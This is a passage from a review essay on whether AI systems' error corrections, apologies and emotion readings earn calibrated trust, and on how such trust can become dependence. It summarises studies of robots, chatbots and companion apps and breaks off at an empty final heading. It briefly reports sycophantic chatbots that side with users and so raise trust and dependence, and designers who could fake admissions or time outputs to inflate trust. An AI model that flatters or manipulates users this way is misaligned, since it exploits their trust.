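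*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that a corrected error reduced trust. Its 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser, in a simulation that used screenshots and messages. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that a chosen course was invalid. Either the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, the adviser called in an AI assistant that found it, or an AI assistant that monitored every session flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

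Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 100. Advisers who worked without AI and made no error averaged 84.6, and those who missed the problem and then corrected themselves averaged 63.9. The error also made people less willing to use the adviser again. The Drew experiment did not compare visible self-correction with an error-free performance in this way. However, the adviser here was a person, and people may find a chatbot's errors easier or harder to forgive.

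The study also doesn't support the idea that outside corrections do extra harm. After an error, advisers who corrected themselves averaged 63.9, those who called in the AI averaged 67.3, and those for whom the AI stepped in automatically averaged 72.6. Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three, so the ranking may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of Sen and Lee's result. An assistant working alongside an adviser may not embarrass the adviser the way Dr. Kerry embarrassed Drew.

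People who had watched the AI correct an error trusted it about as much as people whose session had no error. The AI was right every time it intervened, so users may have trusted it too little, although one correct catch is weak evidence of reliability.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, separated admitting an error from repairing it. They had 54 people assemble puzzles with a one-armed robot that sometimes misplaced a piece, failed to grip one or froze for 15 seconds. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after an error-free first puzzle and 5.69 after the robot's first failure. After a failure, the robot ignored it, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any fixes needed, or explained exactly what it had done and fixed the problem if there was something to fix.

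When the robot had misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it admitted the failure. Whether it also diagnosed and repaired the failure made no detectable difference. A robot that can repair its own mistakes is more reliable than one that only suspects them, so calibrated ratings should have told the two apart. They did lean in the right direction, and with 54 people a real difference could have gone undetected. If the result holds, the admission does most of the work, and it is also the part that is easiest for a designer to fake. (When the robot merely froze, neither reaction changed trust reliably.)

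No study yet seems to have found that people trust a chatbot more after it corrects a consequential error than they would if it had made no error. Chatbots that corrected themselves have been rated above faultless ones, but for humanness and helpfulness, and the errors were typing errors. Sen and Lee cite work in which showing people that a model had been updated raised trust above its initial level, but that added trust may be warranted if the system really improved.

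### Why admitting a mistake might help

People who trusted Drew more after its correction mostly said it seemed honest. This is a sensible inference about humans, because admitting a mistake is embarrassing and someone who wanted to deceive would usually keep quiet. But a chatbot feels no embarrassment, and its developer decides whether it admits errors. A developer who has read that admissions raise ratings has a commercial reason to include them. The more developers do so, the weaker an admission is as evidence of any one system's honesty. It is also weak evidence of accuracy, since an honest system can be wrong most of the time.

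Sen and Lee also draw on attribution theory, which the psychologist Bernard Weiner set out in 1985. It concerns how people explain successes and failures, especially whether they attribute a failure to the person or the circumstances, and to something lasting or temporary. Someone who thinks Drew lacked a piece of information will judge it more kindly than someone who thinks it is bad at facts. The correction encourages the kinder explanation, because a chatbot that was bad at facts would presumably not have found the mistake.

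The kinder explanation could well be true of the spinach error, since a system that has learned the real iron content of spinach should not get it wrong again. Errors in reading feelings often have a more lasting cause. The system in the PAIR study, for example, was poor at judging arousal, probably because it worked only from text. After a text chatbot apologizes for mistaking the nurse's tiredness for anger, it still can't hear her tone of voice. If she concludes that it has learned to tell tiredness from anger, she will expect too much of it.

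The effect of an apology also depends on the kind of failure. Research on trust repair distinguishes competence violations, where someone lacks the expected ability, from integrity violations, where someone breaks a principle such as honesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and two colleagues asked people to judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either out of ignorance or deliberately. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of ignorance, but less when the accusation was dishonesty. The usual explanation is that people forgive a lapse in ability, since competent people sometimes make mistakes, but treat one dishonest act as a sign of a dishonest character.

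Sen and Lee go further, arguing that the best way to repair trust after a competence violation is to show that one can find and fix the problem. The 2004 experiments compared apologies with denials, so this claim needs its own evidence. The distinction between competence and integrity still helps explain the angriest comments about Drew. A false statement about spinach is a failure of competence, but the participant who thought Drew's friendliness was a cover for lying saw it as a failure of integrity. Users could judge a chatbot the same way if it says "I know exactly how you feel" and then turns out to have been guessing.

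The pratfall effect is a different kind of explanation because it concerns liking. In the original experiment, published by Elliot Aronson and colleagues in 1966, students listened to a recording of someone trying out for a quiz team. When the candidate had answered nearly everything correctly, spilling coffee on himself made students like him more, but when he had done badly, it made them like him less. Bluvstein and colleagues point out that in studies where errors had positive effects, the person had nearly always corrected or at least acknowledged them. That fits their finding that typing errors helped only when the agent fixed them.

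The pratfall effect is a poor basis for expecting people to trust emotion inference more after an error. Spilling coffee had nothing to do with the candidate's quiz answers, whereas misreading an emotion is equivalent to getting an answer wrong. The spill also helped only the candidate who had done well on the quiz, and a chatbot that has misread a user several times is more like the candidate who had done poorly.

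Seeming human may also protect a chatbot by making people less curious about its errors. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which minor errors seemed more normal when they came from a more humanlike agent. People then made less effort to work out the cause and stayed more satisfied. Together with the typing studies, this suggests that correcting an error makes a chatbot seem more human, which then leads people to take its later errors less seriously. Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence, but it would weaken the calibration of trust, because users learn from errors only if they wonder what caused them.

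### Misread feelings

No experiment seems to have tested visible self-correction of errors in reading emotions, as the typing studies did for spelling errors. Such an experiment would need to compare a system that misreads the user's emotion and corrects itself with one that misreads it and doesn't, and one that reads it correctly. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) is similar in one respect. In some versions of that experiment, people named the emotions on photographed faces alongside a partner introduced as an AI agent, a robot or a human, and for a period all the partner's answers were wrong. But the faces belonged to strangers, and the experiment varied the partner's accuracy without testing self-correction.

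The results on facts may not apply to emotions, because a chatbot that corrects its reading of someone's feelings also reveals that it has been judging them. The University of South Florida (2026) describes research in which customers reacted badly to service chatbots whose empathetic messages showed that they had recognised the customers' emotions. The customers felt that the chatbot had crossed a boundary and rated it as less competent. When a chatbot tells the nurse that it mistook her tiredness for anger, it reveals that it has judged her mood twice. Customers with a complaint may mind this more than people who have chosen to talk about their feelings, so the reaction could be weaker or absent in a companion app.

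People also check answers about feelings differently from answers about facts. In one experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people adjust boxes that a program had drawn around objects in photographs, where a box is either in the right place or not. Participants who adjusted the boxes trusted the program less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. All the participants thought the program got worse over time, although its accuracy never changed.

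In two further experiments, participants adjusted a program's list of the words that best revealed a text's topic. Choosing these words is partly a matter of opinion. Making corrections no longer lowered trust, and participants thought the program was improving when it wasn't. Participants in the PAIR study had a similar impression of a system whose accuracy showed no reliable improvement. Reading someone's mood falls between the two tasks, because the user is the final authority on whether she is angry but may be unsure whether to score her evening 3 or 4. Honeycutt and colleagues didn't test a system that announced its own errors, but their results suggest that when readings are vague, users may see improvement that isn't there, whether or not the system corrects itself.

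The closest example of a system correcting a misreading of the user's own feelings comes from the Alexa experiment by Cuadra and colleagues, in a group they included for another purpose. For these 30 students, Alexa carried out every request properly but then behaved as if it had failed. It played the relaxing music they had asked for, stopped, and said, "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" The student replied that it had got it right, and Alexa apologised for interrupting and resumed the music. Alexa had therefore said that a student seemed displeased when the student had shown no displeasure, and took this back when the student objected.

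These students felt 0.9 standard deviations less successful than those whose Alexa did as they asked, and they rated Alexa as more anxious than any other group did. Eight of the 30 later said that Alexa had made mistakes and repaired them, although all four requests had gone smoothly. This group's results can't settle the question about trust, because Cuadra and colleagues measured how successful people felt and how calm Alexa seemed. The students also read their replies from a screen, so the displeasure and the denial were both scripted. No group used an Alexa that misjudged their mood and then refused to correct itself.

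One student in the experiment, whose Alexa had made real mistakes and corrected them, wrongly credited it with reading facial expressions. "I thought it had a good ability to see my expressions," the student said, adding that it had immediately noticed the unhappiness. The researchers had asked everyone to imagine that Alexa could see their reactions through a camera, which must have encouraged the remark. But Alexa couldn't see anyone's face, and it would have said the same words whatever the student's expression.

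## Apologies, tone and repeated errors

When the nurse objected, the chatbot changed its reading of her from angry to exhausted and apologised. Only the new reading changed what the chatbot could do for her, since the apology affected just how the exchange felt. A chatbot could also correct its reading without apologising, or apologise and go on treating her as angry. To isolate the effect of an apology on trust, researchers have to keep the correction the same and vary only the apology.

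### A robot that fitted its apology to the user's mood

Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, used a service robot called Temi. Forty people each completed three rounds of packing bags of sweets, and Temi brought them the materials in two loads per round. Both deliveries went well in the first round. In the other two rounds, Temi stopped too far from the person when bringing the second load, then delivered it again with an apology.

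Each participant received two apologies for a failed delivery. One was a fixed sentence about the delay. For the other, a camera filmed the person's reaction to the failure, and the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash described their apparent emotion in a sentence or two, then rewrote the fixed apology to suit it. Someone with crossed arms and a slight frown got a sincere apology for a "significant delay", while someone who was laughing was told "What a wonderful laugh!" Half of the participants got the adapted apology first, and half got the fixed one first.

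The experiment scripted Temi's delivery to fail. The emotion reading was a separate step, and Temi never retracted a wrong reading. The experiment therefore tested apologies for a failed task, some of which were based on a misread emotion, rather than apologies for misreading emotions.

In interviews afterwards, 31 of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apology. The interviewers asked whether they preferred "the emotion-aware apology or the non-emotion-aware one", which may have biased the answers. But participants also gave reasons, saying the adapted apology sounded "sincere" and showed "accountability".

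Trust was roughly 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale with either apology than after the faultless round, and Hong and colleagues found no clear difference between the two apologies. One participant said the robot "wasn't totally trustworthy because it failed twice". The faultless round always came first, so boredom might explain part of the drop, but it can't explain why trust was similar after both apologies. Well-calibrated users should respond this way, since a robot that apologises more gracefully doesn't perform any better.

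Hong and colleagues also compared the model's descriptions with what participants wrote about their own feelings. They used cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The average was 0.693. In a separate dataset of 36 videos of people working with a different robot, the same model's descriptions scored 0.860 against onlookers' descriptions. These scores are not percentages of correct readings. An older system, which described one video only as "neutral person", averaged 0.771 against the same onlookers' descriptions, so a score near 0.7 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

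The gap is consistent with the difference between felt and observed emotion, because the model and the onlookers had only the video. But some of the gap may come from wording. The model and the onlookers were told to describe what "the human is expressing", while participants wrote about themselves. When the researchers made the model answer the onlookers' task with only labels, its score fell from 0.860 to 0.810, so the form of an answer affects the score. The tasks and the people also differed.

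Accuracy was not significantly related to which apology people preferred. Similarity averaged 0.697 for those who chose the adapted apology and 0.678 for those who didn't (*p* = .300). The second group had only nine people, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected. But perceived understanding in PAIR was also nearly unrelated to accuracy.

According to Hong and colleagues, most people who were new to service robots found the apology sincere even when the robot had misread them. One apology thanked a participant for "thoughtful concentration", a description that is easy to accept even when it is wrong. Some participants with experience of robotics thought the adapted apologies patronising. One called the repeated apology "very disrespectful", and another felt that the robot was just a "proxy to the operator". The researchers don't say how many apologies rested on misreadings, so it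 isn't clear how much of the irritation came from being misread and how much from the repeated apology.

### The kind of mistake matters

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of chatbot apology. Its 162 participants read exchanges in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. It got the time of her reservation wrong, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to her, which she took as sexist. After she objected, the chatbot apologised and corrected the mistake. The correction was the same in every version, but the apology was rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), explanatory (how the mistake came about) or empathic (how it might have affected her). Participants chose between two versions at a time.

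| Mistake | Order of preference | Differences unlikely to be chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Invented paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they liked the explanation. But 12% of those who rejected one thought it made excuses or shifted the blame. That complaint fits the biased advice well, since the chatbot had blamed its training data. A few people found the empathic apologies patronising, grovelling or fake.

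None of the mistakes concerned feelings. The biased advice is probably the closest to a misreading of emotion, because in both cases the chatbot has presumed something about the user. If that presumption is why people wanted empathy, the nurse might prefer an apology that says it must be tiresome to be called angry after a night shift to one that explains that typed text carries no tone of voice. But the explanation would be more useful to her, because it would warn her that the chatbot could misread her again.

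People don't necessarily respond well to that kind of warning. After inventing a paper, the explanatory chatbot said that it generated answers from patterns without checking them, then recommended another paper. Anyone who took this explanation seriously would have doubted the new paper too. Across the three mistakes, about 7% of those who rejected an explanatory apology said that the explanation, which gave them information they needed, had made the chatbot less credible.

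Participants judged on behalf of Alice, who was satisfied every time. They chose apologies but did not rate how much they would trust the chatbot after each one. When they rated the mistakes, they were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave a wrong time than after it invented a paper or gave biased advice.

### What an apology restores

Temi's apologies always came with a second delivery. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology without a fix. Thirty students each built a wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot, which had to fetch blocks and count the bricks left in storage. In each task, the robot succeeded once and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

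Average trust before anyone had worked with the robot was 65.3 out of 100. It then moved as follows.

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

After the apology, participants regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points of trust lost in the fetching task (44%) and 38% of the loss in the counting task. But every participant got an apology, so it is unclear how much trust would have returned without one as the annoyance wore off.

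The questionnaire also mixed different kinds of trust. In the fetching task, ratings of warmth, such as how friendly and supportive the robot seemed, rose back to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of competence had dropped to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. Some of the recovery in measured trust therefore reflected a better opinion of the robot's warmth, not its competence.

The Beta distributions used earlier for the nurse's beliefs give a rough idea of how much of the recovery in trust was justified. Suppose someone starts with Beta(1.3, 0.7), a weak belief that the robot will succeed 65% of the time. One success raises the average to 2.3/3, or 77%, and one failure then lowers it to 2.3/4, or 58%. The actual trust scores in the fetching task were 65, 77 and 57. The match may be luck, since a trust score isn't a probability, and people's scores seem to have changed about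 as much in their second task, when they had more evidence, which should have made the changes smaller. On this model, the rise after the success and the fall after the failure were both reasonable, but the apology should have changed nothing, because the robot had not attempted the task again and the apology showed at most that it could tell it had failed.

Prior attitudes may also matter. Among the five participants with the most pessimistic views of robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several pessimists said that on a noisy building site they would rather have immediate action. That preference is sensible, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

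*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining a failure as an error repaired every measured dimension of trustworthiness. Explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability, leaving doubts about the partner's good will and integrity. Misreading someone's mood is an error, and Sen and Lee also treat errors of competence as repairable. But somebody chose to have the chatbot comment on the nurse's mood, and if she objects to that choice, an apology for getting her mood wrong doesn't address her objection.

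### The second and third error

In Naderi's experiment, 90% of participants said after one failure that they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% said so after two. Those who had given up commonly cited "two errors in two simple tasks", while some who would continue said that the apology and the admission justified one more try. Trust after the apology differed by less than four points between the two tasks. The researchers say they randomised the order of the tasks, so the rows of the table above don't correspond directly to the first and second failures. A company that tracked only trust scores could have missed how many people were about to stop using the robot.

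Trust may fall mostly at the first error. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, Tabatabaei and colleagues found that after the initial drop, average trust stayed roughly level through a second and third failure. They showed 18 people the same failure three times and 36 people three different failures. After the second failure, people who had seen two different failures thought the robot was less intelligent than those who had seen the same one twice. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and the two groups never differed reliably in trust.

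Users can at least learn to expect a repeated error. If the chatbot always mistakes curt typing for anger, the nurse can discount that reading and still use the others. But she can only trust all its readings less if it misreads her in a new way each evening.

The best-known experiment on repeated errors had less encouraging results. The University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes how Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored its trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) adds that denials were the least effective, while the other three strategies ended up about equally effective. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that people may not have had time to recover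 from one mistake before the next.

Esterwood regards the result as a reason to develop better repair strategies. But the result is good for trust calibration, because a robot that has failed three times is probably less reliable than people first assumed, and an apology that fully restored their trust would have misled them.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people trusted a bathing robot less when it began to make mistakes, but their trust rose almost to its original level while the mistakes continued. The researchers couldn't tell why, but they suspect the errors seemed mild. People may have got used to them. This is a concern for emotion inference, because a user who got used to small misreadings in the same way would trust the system about as much as if it had made none.

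Promises to improve are risky when errors repeat. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another experiment they cite, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Chatbots make such promises easily, but many corrections in PAIR didn't last, so "I'll remember that" would often have been false.

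### When the error comes, and how bad it is

The timing of an error can change trust even if accuracy stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched a system check 14 images for either security threats to the military or social media content harmful to children. The system made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was mild or severe and came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

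Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One person whose system got only the first image wrong described it as going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The comparisons between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other also weakened (*p* = .08) when the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake.

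All of the systems that made a mistake were right 13 times out of 14, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences in trust between them. Severity is a fair reason to trust a system less, since a serious false alarm can lead to deaths. It is harder to justify trusting a system less because of when it made its mistake. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this timing effect by ordering outputs so that a session ends "on a high note". A chatbot that always follows a misreading with an apology and a helpful suggestion does something similar, whether or not anyone intended it.

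*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports the opposite pattern. An early error reduced people's reliance on a prediction algorithm substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases with algorithmic advice and found that trust fell after both early and late errors. These results may be compatible, because a late error could reduce trust most at first but least in the long run. Freel and colleagues asked about trust just after the last image, when a late mistake was still fresh, and did not check whether the effect lasted.

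In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of errors also stopped mattering when people had more control over how they used the predictions. Someone chatting about her day has a lot of control over how she uses an emotion reading, so timing may have little effect on her reliance. The severity of an error probably still matters, because mistaking despair for tiredness could be dangerous, while mistaking tiredness for anger is only annoying.

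### Can a repaired failure be better than none?

Customer service researchers have long debated a stronger claim, the service recovery paradox. It holds that customers are more satisfied after a company repairs a failure well than if nothing had gone wrong. If trust in emotion inference worked the same way, an occasional misreading, repaired well, would increase users' trust in a chatbot.

de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, pooled the studies that had tested the claim. Positive correlations in the table favour the well-repaired failure and negative ones favour faultless service.

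| Outcome | Samples | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | .125 | Yes |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | −.07 | No |
| Recommending the company | 6 | −.08 | No |
| Company's image | 2 | −.08 | No |

The paradox held for satisfaction, with a correlation equivalent to about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not for people's intention to return. There was a similar gap between liking Temi's apology and trusting Temi.

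Even the result for satisfaction is fragile. It came mainly from four studies of hotels, which averaged .495, while restaurants averaged .044 and other services −.057. De Matos and colleagues also left out one study of 48,183 customers because it would have outweighed the rest, which had 7,502 in total. That choice is defensible, but it excluded most of the customers in the available studies.

Only one of the studies measured trust. The studies also compared faultless service with the best recoveries, and a hotel can make up for a lost booking with a better room, while a chatbot that has misread someone can offer little except a better reading and some kind words. De Matos and colleagues expected the paradox to be weaker after a second failure, after a severe one, or when customers think the cause will persist. Too few studies had tested these conditions for them to check, but the last may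 apply to text chatbots, since the cause of their misreadings often persists.

### Rupture and repair in therapy

Psychotherapy offers a more encouraging comparison, because working through misunderstandings about feelings is part of therapy. A rupture is a breakdown in the collaboration between therapist and client, or a strain in their bond. The client may confront the therapist or withdraw, for example by going quiet. According to *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, therapists repair a rupture by inviting the client to talk about the problem, exploring how it felt and taking at least part of the responsibility.

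Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse outcomes, with a correlation of −.21. Two earlier meta-analyses found that repair was associated with better outcomes. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* gives their correlations as .24 (three studies, 148 people) and .29 (11 studies, 1,314 people).

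These correlations are modest, and repair may not have caused the improvement. Clients who are already getting better may find it easier to make up with their therapist. If repair itself helps, training therapists in it should improve clients' outcomes, but the later of the two meta-analyses found no significant effect. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose making repair the main treatment for some clients and leaving it out for others, but nobody has tested this yet.

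The recovery paradox also has a version in therapy. *Using Interpersonal Dimensions of Personality and Personality Pathology* cites the later meta-analysis as showing that clients do better after repaired ruptures than with no ruptures. But Babl and colleagues, one of whom led that meta-analysis, still list the difference between repaired and unrepaired ruptures as a question for future research, so the stronger claim that repaired ruptures are better than none needs more support.

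The comparison between therapy and chatbots fails in several ways. Therapy studies measure whether clients' symptoms or relationships improve, not whether clients trust the therapist's next guess about their feelings as much as they should. A rupture can help even if the therapist's guesses never improve, because a client who objects and finds that the relationship survives has learned something she can use in other relationships.

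That lesson requires a therapist who could have reacted badly. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that a person whose apology is rejected will rarely give in completely, and may ask what was wrong with it or push back. A chatbot that accepts every objection gives its user no practice with such responses. It may also miss the ruptures that matter most. A therapist can see a client fold her arms and stop talking, but a user who feels misread can close the window, which leaves a text chatbot with no further cues.

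## How trust in a system's readings can become dependence

The nurse didn't close the window. The next evening she went back to the chatbot that had misread her and asked it what she was feeling. One return visit is reliance, not yet dependence. A misreading followed by a correction could push her towards dependence in three ways, and repeated misreadings could push her away from it:

- She feels understood once the chatbot has corrected itself, and she comes back for more of that feeling.
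- She has to explain herself to correct it, so she discloses more and grows attached.
- She lets the chatbot decide what she is feeling and gets out of the habit of deciding for herself.
- It misreads her so often that she gives up on it.

No study seems to have followed people after a misreading to see whether they became dependent. The PAIR study checked the system's readings, and one participant missed the companion afterwards, but it didn't measure dependence. The research that measured dependence didn't include such a check, so the evidence for all four possibilities is indirect.

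### What the scales measure

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used separate questionnaires to measure emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence means distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers preoccupation with the chatbot, lost sleep, hiding one's use from others, and turning to the chatbot for relief from helplessness or anxiety. People who score high tend to be more depressed and distressed. Critics object that heavy use isn't a disorder unless the person has lost control of it and it is doing damage.

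*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) treats the AI more like a partner. It includes the item "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life" and also covers guilt at neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it.

Questions like these could easily miss the loss of judgment that matters most for emotion inference. A user could sleep well, feel no distress when the chatbot is offline, and still have stopped deciding for herself whether she is angry.

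### The pull of feeling understood

Fang and colleagues had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice). People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and their emotional dependence was low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

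By the end of the month, participants who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend, or thought it shared their emotions were also more emotionally dependent on it. But those who thought it recognised their negative emotions and showed concern socialised more with other people, which doesn't fit well with the idea that feeling understood leads to dependence. These correlations were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the chatbot at the end of the month, so the results can't show which came first. Fang and colleagues also didn't compare the chatbot's readings with what people felt.

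*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a firmer result from the same experiment, because it compares randomly assigned topics. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those with personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% for people who chose their own topics, and negligible for people with non-personal ones.

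The preferences of people with personal topics had moved furthest from human listeners, yet these people scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than those who chose their own topics (by 0.06 points out of 5). Both results can be true if people start to prefer a chatbot as a listener long before they would miss it. However, these were stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth by adding or subtracting a pattern of activity inside the language model Llama-3.1-70B. The warm versions joked and claimed to have emotions and experiences of their own, while the cold ones stayed formal. In the longer of two trials, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

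On 100-point scales, people with the warm versions felt 10.3 points better understood than people with the cold ones, and 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. This fits the idea that feeling understood creates attachment, but over the month the two measures diverged in every group. The feeling of being understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week, while sadness at parting rose by 1.9. Most of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to wanting something more while liking it less. Feeling understood may help start an attachment, but it doesn't seem to sustain it.

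The researchers measured how well people felt understood but not how accurately the model read them. Feeling understood and being read accurately were nearly unrelated in the PAIR study, so a system that reads people badly could attract them in the same way.

People may be drawn to a system that agrees with them as much as to one that understands them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight turns with a model that sided either with or against them. After the live chats, people whose model had sided with them were about 25% more convinced that they had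 been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions.

The "dependence" in the title refers to that last rating, which people gave after a single exchange. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral version either, so approval may have attracted people or disapproval may have put them off. The nurse's second visit follows a row with her sister, and a chatbot that takes her side could earn her trust without reading her feelings correctly. The chatbot also agrees with her when it concedes that she wasn't angry, but the experiments concerned people's conduct and didn't test emotion readings.

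Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that an illusion of empathy leads to misplaced trust and dependence unless users recognise that the system doesn't feel anything. They examined how six chatbots replied to ten prompts each, but didn't measure any effect on users. Recognising that a chatbot has no feelings may not be enough, since *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities.

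There is moderate evidence that feeling understood is associated with attachment, and fairly good evidence that a month of personal conversation shifts people's preferences towards AI. It is unknown whether correcting a misreading adds to either effect.

### Explaining oneself to be understood

The nurse corrected the chatbot by telling it that she had been up for twenty hours. She might never have mentioned this if it had read her correctly. A system that makes mistakes therefore gets more personal information from its users, at least from those who correct it, and many people feel closer to someone they have confided in.

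Kirk and colleagues found some support for a link between disclosure and reliance. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy debates with a model. Those who discussed emotional topics felt more comfortable disclosing personal information, and the difference grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points over the month. They also relied on the model more, by 8.6 points on average, meaning they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions or acted on its advice. But people debating policy have little to confide and no personal advice to follow, so disclosure may not have caused the reliance.

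In Fang and colleagues' experiment, text users disclosed more than voice users and ended up slightly more dependent, by 0.07 points compared with the neutral voice and 0.11 compared with the engaging one. Personal topics also invited disclosure but were associated with slightly less dependence, though this difference faded among people who talked for longer each day.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks more closely at individual users of companion chatbots, who expressed dependency after disclosing a problem and receiving support. This order is consistent with disclosure contributing to dependency, but the support alone could explain the dependency.

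However, the best evidence on whether disclosure or heavy use comes first suggests that disclosure is more a result of heavy use than a cause of it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had disclosed more at the start were not using it more intensively or more for companionship a year later, and they were no more likely to be using it at all (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.09). But people who had used it intensively at the start disclosed more later.

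Zhang and colleagues asked about disclosure in general, and nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey. Explaining oneself to correct a mistake may feel quite different from confiding by choice. Correcting a mistake takes effort, and several PAIR participants gave up on it. Sen and Lee's finding on self-disclosure doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned how far people changed their minds about a fact. On the present evidence, disclosure through correction is a weak explanation of dependence.

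### Letting the machine name the feeling

The nurse comes closest to this kind of dependence on the second evening, when she asks the system what she is feeling. KnowMe's users left descriptions they disagreed with uncorrected, and false feedback has changed what people report feeling. Those studies show people deferring on one occasion. To show dependence, researchers would have to find that people become less able, or less willing, to name their feelings without asking the system.

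The closest evidence is a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, which Fabes and colleagues summarise. People who used chatbots more often were more attached to them, and attachment went with higher well-being but lower self-concept clarity (a clear and stable sense of who one is). A survey at one point in time can't show whether attachment makes people less sure of who they are or whether people who are already unsure attach more readily. Self-concept clarity is also different from the ability to recognise a current emotion, such as anger.

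Suh, Hadley and Saha followed 114 adults for a year after a five-week experiment. People with stronger motives for using AI, whether to escape, socialise, have fun or get things done, scored higher on problematic use a year later. This link depended much more on whether they used AI to manage their feelings and work through difficulties than on how often they used it. Even people who had wanted AI for practical purposes were at greater risk of problematic use if their use became emotional.

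Part of that finding may result from the choice of questions, because turning to a chatbot for relief from helplessness or anxiety counts towards the problematic use score and is also a way of managing feelings. Suh and colleagues didn't ask who decided what the feelings were or check any readings.

They cite a comparable case from medicine, a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI improved performance at first but gradually eroded the doctors' expertise and independent judgment. A hospital can detect this loss by taking the AI away and checking diagnoses, but no test would show whether the nurse had lost some of her ability to tell tiredness from anger. It is plausible that people let a system name their feelings for them, but this explanation for dependence has the weakest evidence of the three.

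### Why a misread user might stay

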